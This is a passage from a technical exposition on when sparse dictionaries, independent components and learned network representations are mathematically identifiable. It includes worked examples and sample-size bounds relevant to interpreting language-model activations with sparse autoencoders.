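| (0, 1, 2, 0) | $d_2 + 2d_3$ | $d_2 + 2d_3$ |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | $d_3 + d_4$ | $d_3 + d_4$ |
| (1, 1, 1, 3) | $2d_4 + d_5$ | $2d_4 + d_5$ |

Both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and both represent every activation with two atoms and positive coefficients. More data from the same four pairs wouldn't distinguish them, because $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 = a\,d'_1 + (a+b)\,d_2$ for all $a$ and $b$. The two codes therefore give the second feature different coefficients whenever the first is present. One activation from the missing pair is enough to distinguish the dictionaries. For example, $(2,1,1,1)$ equals $d_1 + d_5$, but the dictionary with $d'_1$ needs three atoms to represent it, $d'_1 + d_2 + d_5$.

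Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also holds in some cases where the spark condition fails, because the atoms only have to be independent within the union of any two supports that occur. For example, suppose the dictionary consists of the five axes of a five-dimensional space and a sixth atom, $d_6 = d_1 + d_3 + d_5$. Arrange the six atoms in a circle, in order, and let the supports be the pairs of neighbours. The activation $d_1 + d_3$ could also be written as $d_6 - d_5$, but the pair $\{1,3\}$ never occurs, and the data still determine the dictionary.

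However, reducing the number of supports doesn't reduce the number of activations needed from each. The rival can still use any of its $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, so the pigeonhole step still requires more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ activations per support. With 4,096 supports in a circle, the total for the running example is about $5 \times 10^{101}$. Garfinkle and Hillar suggest replacing the pigeonhole step with a probabilistic one, similar to the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. In their simulations with small collections of supports, the probability of success quickly approached 1 once the number of samples passed a small fraction of the number that guarantees success. It is an open problem how many samples are necessary.

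Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, prove that a number of samples polynomial in $n$, $m$ and $k$ is enough to determine the dictionary. They assume that every nonzero coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that the dictionary satisfies a strong form of restricted isometry. The supports can then be almost arbitrary, as long as every three atoms occur together in some small fraction of the samples. They also construct an example in which every two atoms occur together in many samples, but the data do not determine the dictionary. Their proof tests candidate directions one at a time. If a direction is close to an atom, its inner products with the activations cluster near 0 and $\pm 1$. For other directions, a noticeable share of the inner products fall elsewhere or, in one special case, a further check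 on averages fails. Trying every direction would take exponential time, so the proof shows that the dictionary is unique but does not give a practical way to find it.

The condition on triples is much easier to meet than the earlier ones. If supports were uniformly random, each of the 11 billion triples in the running example would occur about 430 times in $5 \times 10^8$ activations. But the number of samples that suffices includes the factor $knm/q$, where $q$ is the fraction of samples that contain a given triple. This factor is about $10^{14}$, before multiplying by unspecified constants and a further term for accuracy. In a real model, many triples of features probably never occur together.

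The fixed size of the coefficients also matters. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ occur only together, with random signs, every activation that contains them contains $\pm(d_1 + d_2)$ or $\pm(d_1 - d_2)$. A rival dictionary with $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$ as atoms would fit the data using fewer atoms. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's assumptions exclude it only because these vectors are too long. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, their sum and difference have length 1.41, but restricted isometry keeps all atoms close to length 1. A researcher who didn't know the sizes of the coefficients in advance could not exclude the rival. When the sizes can vary within a fixed range, their theorem instead requires that, for every atom and every small group of other atoms, some samples contain the atom and none of the group. In the five-atom example above, $d_1$ fails this condition because it never occurs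 without $d_2$.

### Errors in the data and errors in the atoms

So far the reconstruction has been exact, but Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers approximate reconstruction. Suppose that the true dictionary satisfies their conditions, and that the rival reproduces each noise-free activation $Dz$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Then, after reordering and rescaling the rival atoms,

$$\|d_i - d'_i\| \le C\varepsilon \quad \text{for every atom, provided that } \varepsilon < \frac{L}{C} .$$

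The error in the atoms is therefore at most proportional to the error in the data. $L$ measures how far apart the atoms are. For unit-length atoms with mutual coherence $\mu$, it equals $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/2}$, which is at most 0.71. The constant $C$ is larger when $r$ is larger, when the spans of different supports are closer together, and when activations from the same support are closer to linearly dependent. If the spark condition also holds and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the error in the coefficients has a similar bound.

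The limit on $\varepsilon$ is necessary, as a case with $k = 1$ shows. Suppose the data consist of the perpendicular atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with coefficient 1. Then $C$ is 1 and the limit is 0.71. A rival dictionary could represent both activations with the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ and leave its other atom unused. Its error on each activation would equal the limit, but it would have merged two features into one.

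For 40 active atoms, the limit is much lower. If atoms and activations have unit length, $C$ is at least $(r+1)\sqrt{k}$. A single support cannot isolate an atom from the 39 others in it, so $r$ is at least 2, $C$ is at least 19, and $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.037. Two dictionaries that each fit the same noisy activations to within $\eta$ can have reconstructions that differ by up to $2\eta$, so $\eta$ must be below 0.019. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAE has an error of 0.41, more than 20 times this limit. With the circular arrangement, where $r = 40$, $\eta$ must be below about 0.0014.

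These figures are for the worst possible errors, those that most favour the rival. Garfinkle and Hillar note that random errors in a high-dimensional space may do much less damage. Still, the theorem guarantees nothing about a dictionary with an error as large as that SAE's, even with unlimited data.

In principle, we could test for uniqueness by checking whether a proposed dictionary and its codes meet the theorem's conditions, but, as with spark, nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Garfinkle and Hillar also extend the result from a fixed limit $k$ to the dictionary with the fewest nonzero coefficients in total, which requires still more activations per support.

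### As many atoms as dimensions

The required number of samples is much smaller if the dictionary is complete, meaning that it has $m = n$ linearly independent atoms. Cohen and Gillis count hyperplanes instead of supports. An activation that doesn't use some atom lies in the hyperplane spanned by the other $m-1$. There are only $m$ such hyperplanes, and they determine the dictionary, because each atom lies on the line where the $m-1$ hyperplanes containing it intersect.

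Suppose that some activations lie on one of the true hyperplanes, that any $m-1$ of them are independent, and that the rival does not have this hyperplane. Each rival hyperplane can then contain at most $m-2$ of these activations, because $m-1$ of them would span the true hyperplane. Together, the $m$ rival hyperplanes account for at most $m(m-2)$ places. But each activation takes up at least $m-k$ places, since its rival code has at least $m-k$ zeros. So if the number of activations on the hyperplane is more than

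$$\frac{m(m-2)}{m-k} ,$$

the rival must have this hyperplane after all. If every true hyperplane has this many activations, the dictionary is unique.

For 768 atoms with up to 384 active, this means 1,533 activations per hyperplane. Each activation lies on at least 384 hyperplanes, so the total could be as low as 3,066 if the activations are spread evenly. By contrast, there are more than $10^{229}$ possible supports.

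But the theorem suits codes that are only moderately sparse, and no dataset can meet its condition when only 40 of the 768 atoms are active. The dataset would need 809 activations on each hyperplane, with any 767 of them linearly independent. Among the activations on one hyperplane, those that lack a second atom span at most 766 dimensions, so there can be at most 766 of them. Each of the other 767 atoms must then be active in at least 43 of the 809 activations. That requires at least 32,981 nonzero coefficients, but 809 activations with 40 active atoms each have only 32,360.

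Identifiability depends on where the activations lie as well as how many there are. Georgiev and colleagues had claimed that, when each code has exactly one zero, $m$ activations on each hyperplane are enough if any $m-1$ of them are independent. Cohen and Gillis give a counterexample in three dimensions, using two different dictionaries of three atoms. Each dictionary has three planes spanned by pairs of its atoms, and every plane of one meets every plane of the other in a line, which gives nine lines. With one activation on each line, every plane contains three activations, any two of them independent, but both dictionaries code every activation with two atoms.

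The same construction works in any dimension $m$ and gives $m^3 - 2m^2$ activations that two dictionaries fit equally well. In 768 dimensions that is about 450 million activations, close to the size of the training set above, though with 767 atoms active at a time. Randomly placed activations would almost never fall into this arrangement. Adding one activation at random to one of the three planes uniquely determines that plane, and nine activations are enough to determine all three if four lie on one plane, three more on another and the last two on the third.

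When the codes are random, results for complete dictionaries also cover much sparser data. Cohen and Gillis cite work by Spielman and colleagues in which roughly $m \log m$ samples are enough if $k$ is at most about $\sqrt{m}$. For 768 atoms, $m \ln m$ is about 5,100, ignoring constants. *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) shows that a number of samples proportional to $m \log m$ also makes the true dictionary a local minimum of the L1 objective with high probability, for up to about $1/\mu^2$ active atoms on average. This is weaker than uniqueness because it excludes only alternatives close to the true dictionary.

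None of this carries over directly to features in superposition. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the 4,095 atoms left after removing one normally still span the whole space, so a zero coefficient doesn't confine an activation to a hyperplane, and the counting argument no longer applies.

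## Independent components: recovery without sparsity

The theorems in the previous section exclude rival dictionaries by counting which atoms each activation uses. Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from a different assumption, which has nothing to do with zeros. It models the data as

$$x = As ,$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and the $m$ entries of $s$ are statistically independent random variables called sources. Knowing the values of some sources then tells us nothing about the others. In the standard example, several microphones record several people who are talking at once. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, and ICA tries to work out the weights and the voices from the recordings alone.

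$A$ corresponds to the dictionary $D$ and $s$ to the code $z$, but every source may be active all the time. As before, we can ignore the order and scale of the columns. We can also ignore constants added to the sources, since they only shift the mean of $x$. The theorems below assume that we know the exact distribution of $x$, as if we had unlimited data.

### Why Gaussian sources fail

Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, so it looks the same from every direction. If $Q$ is a rotation, the entries of $Qs$ are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, and

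$$As = (AQ^{\top})(Qs) .$$

$A$ and $AQ^\top$ therefore produce data with the same distribution, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) stresses how large this ambiguity is, since $Q$ can be any rotation.

Rotating two independent non-Gaussian sources makes them dependent, unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. For example, let each source be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so that $(s_1, s_2)$ is a corner of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the corners lie on the axes, at $(\pm 1.41, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1.41)$. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero.

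The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that if two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both combinations is Gaussian.

The case of a sum and a difference has a short proof. The characteristic function of a variable $s$ is $\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{its}]$, which determines the distribution of $s$. Let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ are independent, their joint characteristic function is a function of $t$ times a function of $u$, and taking logarithms gives

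$$\psi_1(t+u) + \psi_2(t-u) = f(t) + g(u) .$$

Differentiating once in $t$ and once in $u$ removes the right-hand side and leaves

$$\psi_1''(t+u) = \psi_2''(t-u) .$$

We can vary $t+u$ while holding $t-u$ fixed, so $\psi_1''$ is constant, and by the same argument so is $\psi_2''$. Both logarithms are therefore quadratic, which is true only for Gaussian variables. Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, prove the general theorem for complex variables in a similar way, but use finite differences because the derivatives may not exist.

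In 1994 Pierre Comon used the theorem to determine when a square, invertible $A$ is identifiable. Suppose $As$ and $Br$ have the same distribution, where $B$ is also invertible and the entries of $s$ are independent, as are those of $r$. Let $C = B^{-1}A$. Then $Cs$ has the same distribution as $r$, so its entries are independent. If every column of $C$ has a single nonzero entry, $C$ only reorders and rescales the sources, and $A$ and $B$ have the same columns up to order and scale.

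If $C$ is not a scaled permutation matrix, some source $s_i$ appears in two entries of $Cs$. These entries are independent, so $s_i$ is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The entries must also share a second source, because they would be correlated if $s_i$ were the only one in common. The second source is Gaussian for the same reason. A rival matrix can therefore exist only if at least two sources are Gaussian. Conversely, if two sources are Gaussian, scaling them to equal variance and rotating them gives a rival matrix. So $A$ is identifiable exactly when at most one source is Gaussian.

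### Two sources in two dimensions

Take the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the first section as the columns of $A$. Let each source be 0 with probability 0.9 and $\pm\sqrt{10} \approx \pm 3.16$ with probability 0.05 each, which gives it variance 1. The covariance matrix of $x$ is then $AA^\top$, and rotating $A$ doesn't change it. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the matrix $B$:

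$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.131 & -0.283 \\ 0.566 & 0.566 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^\top = BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} .$$

A researcher who knew only the covariance could arrive at $B$ as easily as at $A$. From $B$, the researcher can compute $y = B^{-1}x$. Its entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but they are mixtures:

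$$y_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt 2} .$$

The fourth-order cumulant shows that something is still wrong. For a variable with mean 0 it is $\kappa_4(s) = \mathbb{E}[s^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2$, which is 0 for a Gaussian. Each source here has $\kappa_4 = 10 - 3 = 7$. For a weighted sum of independent variables, $\kappa_4$ is the sum of the individual cumulants multiplied by the fourth powers of the weights. So $y_1$ has $\kappa_4 = 7/4 + 7/4 = 3.5$. The researcher can now try other directions in the plane of $y_1$ and $y_2$:

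| Angle from the $y_1$ axis | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_4$ of the data along that direction | 3.5 | 4.375 | 6.125 | 7 |

The maximum is at 45 degrees, where the projected data equal $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt2 = s_2$. The perpendicular direction gives $s_1$. Multiplying the two directions by $B$ gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$, the columns of $A$.

Forré proves that this works for any number of sources with variance 1. Among combinations whose squared weights add up to 1, $|\kappa_4|$ is largest only at the single sources with the largest $|\kappa_4|$. If both sources were Gaussian, every entry in the table would be 0. If only $s_1$ were Gaussian, the maximum would still be at $s_2$, and $s_1$ would have to be the perpendicular direction. This is why the sources in a square mixture can still be recovered when one of them is Gaussian.

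A source can also have $\kappa_4 = 0$ without being Gaussian, for example if it takes the values $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each and 0 otherwise. Every entry in the table is then 0 again, but Comon's theorem still guarantees that only one mixing matrix fits. The researcher has to use a higher cumulant, such as the sixth, which is $-6$ for this source and 0 for a Gaussian.

### Directions, distributions and values

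Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, separate three things that we might want to recover. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, gives the definitions, assuming throughout that no two columns of $A$ are parallel:

| Property of the model | What the data determine |
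|---|---|
| Identifiable | The columns of $A$ |
| Unique | The columns of $A$ and the distribution of each source |
| Separable | The value of each source for each observation |

All three properties are defined up to the order and scale of the sources. If the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, each property holds exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. If there are more sources than observed variables, the model is never separable, but it is identifiable whenever no source is Gaussian.

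Three sources in two dimensions show the difference. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 = s_1 + s_3, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3 ,$$

and let each source follow the exponential distribution with mean 1. None of the sources is Gaussian and no two columns are parallel, so the data determine $A$. In this case they also determine the distribution of each source. But the observation $x = (1, 1)$ could come from $s = (0, 0, 1)$, from $(1, 1, 0)$ or from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. In general, it could come from $(1-c,\ 1-c,\ c)$ for any $c$ between 0 and 1.

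Knowing the sources' distributions helps only a little. The joint density of the sources is $e^{-(s_1+s_2+s_3)}$, which is proportional to $e^{c}$ for these candidates. The most probable candidate, at $c = 1$, is only $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the least probable one, and the average value of $c$ is 0.58. No matrix $W$ can recover the sources, since $WA$ has rank at most 2 and recovering three sources requires rank 3.

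A model can also be identifiable without being unique. Eriksson and Koivunen give an example in their paper on complex variables that also works with real numbers. It adds a fourth column, $(1, -1)$, to $A$. With $a_1, \dots, a_4$ for the columns,

$$a_3a_3^\top + a_4a_4^\top = 2\,a_1a_1^\top + 2\,a_2a_2^\top .$$

Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the third and fourth sources therefore has the same effect on the data as adding noise of variance 2 to the first and second. The columns are the same in both cases, but the sources have different distributions.

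Eriksson shows that this cannot happen if the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$ are linearly independent, no source is Gaussian and the characteristic functions of the sources are never zero. Sparse sources meet the last two requirements. If a source is exactly 0 more than half of the time, the zeros contribute more than $\tfrac12$ to its characteristic function and the other values contribute less than $\tfrac12$ in absolute value, so the sum is never zero. In 768 dimensions, up to 295,296 matrices of the form $aa^\top$ can be linearly independent, so 4,096 atoms in general position meet the first requirement too. If the features in the running example were independent, the activations would determine all 4,096 directions and the distribution of every feature's coefficient.

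### One Gaussian source among many

A square mixture tolerates one Gaussian source, but an overcomplete one may not. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, show this with the same two-by-three matrix. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be exponential and $g_1$ and $g_2$ standard Gaussian, all independent. Compare that matrix with a rival whose last column is $(1, 2)$, and give them these sources:

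| Last column | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $v_1$ | $v_2 - g_1 + g_2$ | $g_1 + g_2$ |
| (1, 2) | $v_1 + g_1$ | $v_2$ | $g_2$ |

Both mixtures equal $(v_1 + g_1 + g_2,\ v_2 + 2g_2)$. The sources within each row are independent. In the first row this holds because the sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent. Only the third source in each row is Gaussian, and the data therefore do not determine whether its column is $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$.

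The first two columns are the same in both matrices. Wang and Seigal rely on a classical result that the data always determine the columns of the non-Gaussian sources, however many Gaussian sources there are. Only the column of the Gaussian source can move. The covariance of $x$ is a weighted sum of the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$, and a Gaussian source affects nothing else, since all of its higher cumulants are 0. Moving its column from $a$ to $b$ changes the covariance, but the other sources can compensate if they gain or lose some Gaussian noise. They can do this exactly when $bb^\top$ is a linear combination of the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$. In the example,

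$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = -a_1a_1^\top + 2\,a_2a_2^\top + 2\,a_3a_3^\top .$$

Wang and Seigal's theorem makes this a complete characterisation. Call $A$ identifiable if the data determine its columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for every choice of independent, non-constant sources of which at most one is Gaussian. If no two columns are parallel, $A$ is identifiable if and only if every matrix of the form $bb^\top$ that is a linear combination of $a_1a_1^\top, \dots, a_ma_m^\top$ has $b$ parallel to one of the columns.

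Whether an $n \times m$ matrix in general position is identifiable depends almost entirely on its size. It is identifiable if $m \le n(n-1)/2$ and not if $m > n(n-1)/2 + 1$. This comes from counting dimensions. Symmetric $n \times n$ matrices have $n(n+1)/2$ free entries, and the matrices $bb^\top$ form a family with only $n$ parameters, so the span of a small enough number of them generally contains no others, up to scaling. In two dimensions the bound $n(n-1)/2$ is 1. Two sources are an identifiable exception, but three are too many. In 768 dimensions the bound is 294,528, about 72 times the number of atoms in the running example.

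Identifiability can still fail for matrices in special positions. If three columns lie in one plane, every $bb^\top$ with $b$ in that plane is a linear combination of the three matrices $a_ja_j^\top$. A Gaussian source on any of the three columns could then have almost any other direction in the plane. This happens in any number of dimensions when one atom of the dictionary is the sum of two others.

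If activations have the form $x = As + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian and independent of the sources, we can treat the noise as additional Gaussian sources, and the data still determine every column of $A$ that belongs to a non-Gaussian source. This guarantee is stronger than the one for sparse codes in the previous section, which limited the size of the error. But it requires $\varepsilon$ to be independent of the sources and exactly Gaussian, and the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct need not be either.

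### Independence compared with sparsity

Neither assumption implies the other. Suppose that each of 4,096 features is active on 40 in every 4,096 inputs, independently of the rest. The number of active features then averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 6, and exceeds 60 on roughly one input in a thousand. So independent features can violate a strict limit of 40. Conversely, if exactly 40 features are active on every input, the features cannot be fully independent, because once we know which 40 are active, we know the rest are off.

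Independence assumes more than sparse coding does about how features relate to one another, and it gives stronger results. The sparse-coding theorems need a separate richness condition, whereas independence ensures that every combination of features eventually occurs. The sparse-coding theorems also compare only dictionaries with the same number of atoms. In ICA, if no source is Gaussian, the data determine the number of sources too, because any other independent representation without parallel columns must contain the same columns. The ICA theorems also allow any number of sources to be active at once.

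Sparse sources also make ICA easier in practice. Eriksson finds it striking that two observed variables are in theory enough to find the columns for any number of non-Gaussian sources. He suspects that the real limit depends on how quickly a sum of many sources starts to look Gaussian. Suppose there are 4,096 random unit-length atoms in 768 dimensions. The sources have variance 1 and take three values, as in the two-source example, but are nonzero on only 1% of inputs, so each has a $\kappa_4$ of $100 - 3 = 97$. Dividing the activations' $\kappa_4$ along a direction by their squared variance along it measures how non-Gaussian they look in that direction. This ratio is about 0.07 along a random direction and about 2.5 along an atom. If the sources were instead uniformly distributed over an interval, the ratio along an atom would be only $-0.03$, which is much harder to detect from limited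 data.

The weakness of assuming independence is that concepts in text are not independent. For example, two features might have the perpendicular atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with each feature equal to 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. If they were independent, both would be active on 1% of inputs. If both are instead active on 5% because they concern related subjects, their correlation is 0.44.

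As in the two-source example, ICA first transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the sources were independent, their atoms would now be perpendicular. The two true atoms instead meet at 116 degrees, so at most one of the perpendicular atoms that ICA returns can be correct. If the error is split evenly, each returned atom is tilted 13 degrees towards the other. More data cannot remove this error, because it comes from wrongly assuming that the sources are independent.

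Sparse coding tolerates this kind of dependence. In the example with five atoms in four dimensions, the pair $\{1,2\}$ could occur a hundred times as often as any other pair, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem would still apply, because it requires only enough activations from each pair. That argument fails in more extreme cases, such as when $d_1$ never occurs without $d_2$. Independence fails sooner, as soon as two features occur together more or less often than chance predicts. A correlation of 0.001 will hardly change the recovered atoms, but a language model has millions of pairs of features, and many of them will be more strongly related.

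Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's theorem falls between the two because it allows almost any supports but requires random signs. Random signs make any two coefficients uncorrelated even if the features always occur together, so the first step of ICA would still work. A ReLU SAE lacks this advantage because its coefficients are never negative.

Both ICA and sparse coding also assume that the features combine linearly. The next section considers what happens when they do not.

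### How sparsity brings the source values back

Once ICA has found $A$, recovering the source values is the same problem as recovering sparse codes for known directions, so the results on spark apply with $A$ in place of $D$.

The three columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ have a spark of 3, so if at most one source is active, the observation $(1, 1)$ can come only from $s = (0, 0, 1)$. Suppose each source is independently active with probability 0.05, and its value varies continuously when active. Then about 14.3% of observations are nonzero. In about 95% of these, a single source is active and we can read off its value exactly. In the remaining 5%, two or three are active. The observation is then not parallel to any column, so we know that more than one source is active. But any two columns can reproduce it, so we cannot tell which sources are responsible.

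If the 4,096 features in the running example were independent, with an average of 40 active, the number active would almost never exceed the spark limit of 384. If the activations had no error, we could therefore use ICA to find the directions and sparsity to find the coefficients. With an error as large as Nelson and colleagues measured, the coefficients would be as uncertain as they were when we assumed that $D$ was known.

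We can also choose the most probable code, given $A$ and the distributions of the sources. If the sources follow Laplace distributions with equal scale, each with density proportional to $e^{-|s|/b}$, their joint density depends only on the sum of their absolute values, so L1 minimisation gives the most probable code.

This code is sparse even if the true one is not. For the exponential sources above, minimizing the sum for $x = (1,1)$ also gives $(0, 0, 1)$, with two sources at exactly zero, although an exponential source is never exactly zero. Sparsity recovers the source values only if the sources were sparse, and the sparse output of an L1 method is not evidence that they were.

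## Whether a network represents underlying variables linearly

The uniqueness theorems so far assume that activations are a linear mixture, $x = Dz$ or $x = As$. But a network computes a layer's activations by applying many nonlinear operations to text or images. If the variables behind the input enter the activations nonlinearly, no dictionary has those variables as its codes, and the theorems can't identify them. So we need a separate reason to expect linearity.

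### Nonlinear mixtures of independent sources

In linear ICA, independence is enough to find the mixing matrix if no source is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough if the mixture can be any smooth invertible function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) describes the standard counterexample, the Darmois construction. It replaces the first observed variable with its cumulative probability, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid x_1)$, and so on. Each new variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever values the earlier ones take, so the new variables are all independent of each other.

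For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be exponential sources with mean 1, and suppose that we observe $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$. Given the total, $s_2$ is uniform between 0 and that total, so the construction gives

$$y_1 = 1 - (1 + s_1 + s_2)\,e^{-(s_1+s_2)}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2}{s_1 + s_2} .$$

One new variable depends only on the total and the other only on the share of $s_2$. They are independent and together determine both sources, but each mixes the two. We cannot tell from the data whether it was generated by drawing two sources and adding them or by drawing a total and a share.

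Knowing the distribution of the sources doesn't help either. Gresele and colleagues describe how to transform each source separately into a standard Gaussian, rotate the result, and then undo the transformations. The new sources have the same distribution as the old ones, but they are mixtures of them.

The sources can be identifiable again if we also observe another variable, such as a time stamp or a class label, and the sources are independent given its value. Networks that learn to predict labels or next tokens have this kind of information.

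### Two networks with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that turn the last-layer activation $f(c)$ for a context $c$ into probabilities for the next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{e^{f(c)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(c)^\top g(y')}} .$$

Here $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each token. GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers all have this form. Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives every token the same probability in every context. If we divide the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

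$$(g(a) - g(b))^\top f(c) = (g'(a) - g'(b))^\top f'(c) .$$

For $n$ pairs of tokens, we can collect the differences as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, so that $L^\top f(c) = L'^\top f'(c)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(c)$ equals $f(c)$ times an invertible matrix that is the same for every $c$. The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are at least $n + 1$ tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000.

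This helps identify sparse features, because the second model's activations are the first model's multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, which changes the atoms but not the codes, as the first section showed. $M$ also preserves the spark, because it doesn't change which sets of atoms are linearly dependent. However, $M$ can change the mutual coherence, so L1 minimisation might recover the codes in one model but not the other.

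*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the models to have different dimensions. Then only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions have to be linearly related between models. For instance, if all the token vectors share the same third coordinate, the third coordinate of the activation can be any function of the context.

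The models' predictions must also agree very closely. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are almost identical but whose activations are not close to linearly related. In the first model, all the token vectors have the same length, and each activation lies nearest to the vector of its most likely token. The second model keeps this arrangement but swaps the tokens' positions, so the two models agree on the most likely token but rank the others differently. Longer token vectors concentrate the probability on the top token, so this disagreement affects the predictions less. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between the predictions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for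 linearly related activations, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers. Two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee linearly similar representations. The KL divergence between the two runs was above 1.1, which means their predictions differed. The pair is therefore not evidence of how often trained models with nearly identical predictions have different representations.

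Nielsen and colleagues proved that activations are similar if the models agree on the log probabilities of unlikely labels as well as likely ones. Their bound on the dissimilarity is $2n$ times the distance between the models, so in 768 dimensions it is informative only for distances below about 0.00065.

### From agreement to the true variables

Roeder and colleagues' theorem compares two learned models, which could both represent the variables behind the data in the same nonlinear way. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, instead compared a trained classifier with the process that generated its data. In their model, the variables behind each example form a unit-length vector $z$, and an invertible function turns $z$ into the input. Each class has its own unit vector $v_c$, and its examples cluster around that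 vector with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}$, which is roughly a normal distribution on a sphere. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(b \mid z)} = \kappa\,(v_a - v_b)^\top z .$$

This equation has the same form as the one for two models, with the true variables in place of one model's activations. So a network that predicts the true probabilities has activations that are linear in $z$.

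In simulations with 5 variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance of the true variables. With 20 variables it explained 82.1%, and with 5 variables in much tighter clusters ($\kappa = 50$) it explained 65.5%. These two cases meet the theorem's assumptions, so training on 1,000 samples evidently did not get close enough to the optimum. Reizinger and colleagues also found that linear classifiers could predict most human-annotated properties of photographs, such as brightness, from the activations of ImageNet models. This result is weaker than the theorem's conclusion, because a linear classifier can succeed on a property that the activations represent nonlinearly.

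### Sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions

Reizinger and colleagues' unit-length vectors don't suit sparse variables, and they have no more entries than the activations have dimensions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, remove both restrictions. They assume that $m$ variables $z$ determine the input through an invertible function and that the labels follow

$$p(y \mid z) = \text{softmax}(Wz) ,$$

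where $W$ has one row per label, and softmax exponentiates the entries and divides them by their sum. The network turns the input into an activation $h(z)$ with $n$ entries and predicts the label as $\text{softmax}(U h(z))$. The important quantity is the effective dimension $r$, the rank of $W$ after subtracting the average row, which has no effect on the probabilities. It counts the independent combinations of variables that influence the label.

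Zhou and Klindt consider two ways in which such data could arise. In the generative setting the label comes first, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. Given label $y$, each variable follows an exponential distribution with its own rate $\lambda_i(y)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(y \mid z) = \sum_i \log \lambda_i(y) - \sum_i \lambda_i(y)\, z_i + \text{terms that are the same for every } y,$$

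provided that the labels are equally common. Zhou and Klindt also assume that the first sum is the same for every label, so only the part that is linear in $z$ matters. In this setting they take $r = m$. In the discriminative setting the variables come first, as when someone looks at a photograph and labels it. The variables can then have any distribution, but the softmax relation is a direct assumption. Here $W = U^*A^*$, where $A^*$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns, and $r$ may be much smaller than $m$.

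**Enough dimensions.** If $n \ge r$, every network that minimises the loss satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W .$$

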